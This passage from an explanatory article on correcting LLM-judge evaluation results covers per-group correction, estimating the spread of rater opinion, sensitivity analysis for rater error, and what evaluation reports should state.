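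One solution is to estimate each group's rate separately. In the two-language example, a correction based on equal numbers of labels from both languages gives the correct combined rate of 20%. But when the same correction is applied to each language, it gives 24.4% and 15.6%, although the true rate is 20% in both. Correcting each language separately removes this error, but every language then needs its own labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts a judge's confidence group by group, warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. If raters from different communities disagree, researchers can also calculate a separate estimate from each community's labels.

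Researchers can also estimate the spread of human opinion instead of a majority verdict. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) does this by comparing panels of judges with the distribution of human answers. Suppose 35% of raters object to each of 1,000 posts. Even a perfect correction would produce an estimate of zero offensive posts if it used majority labels, but an average objection rate of 35% if it targeted the share of raters who object. One randomly chosen rater per labelled post is enough to estimate that average, but counting the posts that offend at least 30% of people takes several raters per post.

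Another response is to run a sensitivity analysis (unrelated to the judge's sensitivity), which recalculates the result under different assumptions about the raters' errors. Suppose the corrected rate is 20%. If the raters missed 30% of the violations and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6%. If they missed none but wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable outputs, it would be 0.15 / 0.95, or 15.8%. The analysis shows whether a conclusion, such as one model being safer than another, would still hold if the raters made plausible mistakes. It can't show which figure is right, because nobody has measured the raters' error rates.

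### What an evaluation report should state

Many evaluations don't report enough for readers to check a correction. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. The table combines Fiedler's checklist with precautions against the other problems above.

| What to state | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The raw result, the corrected result and the method | How much the correction changed |
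| The judge model and its full prompt, with results for several sets of examples if the prompt contains any | Whether the correction belongs to the judge that produced the results, and how much the examples matter |
| How the researchers chose the labelled outputs, and whether they also tuned the judge on them | Whether the labels match the outputs and give a fair test |
| Who the raters were, what instructions they had, whether they saw the judge's verdicts, and how the researchers settled disagreements | Whose standard the corrected result reflects |
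| The four counts of human and judge verdicts for each model, language and community | Sensitivity, specificity, J and the correction itself |
| A confidence interval, and the sources of uncertainty it covers | Whether it allows for the small number of human labels |

The four counts (23, 15, 8 and 154) are the most useful entry, because a reader can use them and the raw rate of 16% to reproduce every estimate in the constructed example. Separate counts for each model or language also show whether the judge is much worse for one than for another. If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.
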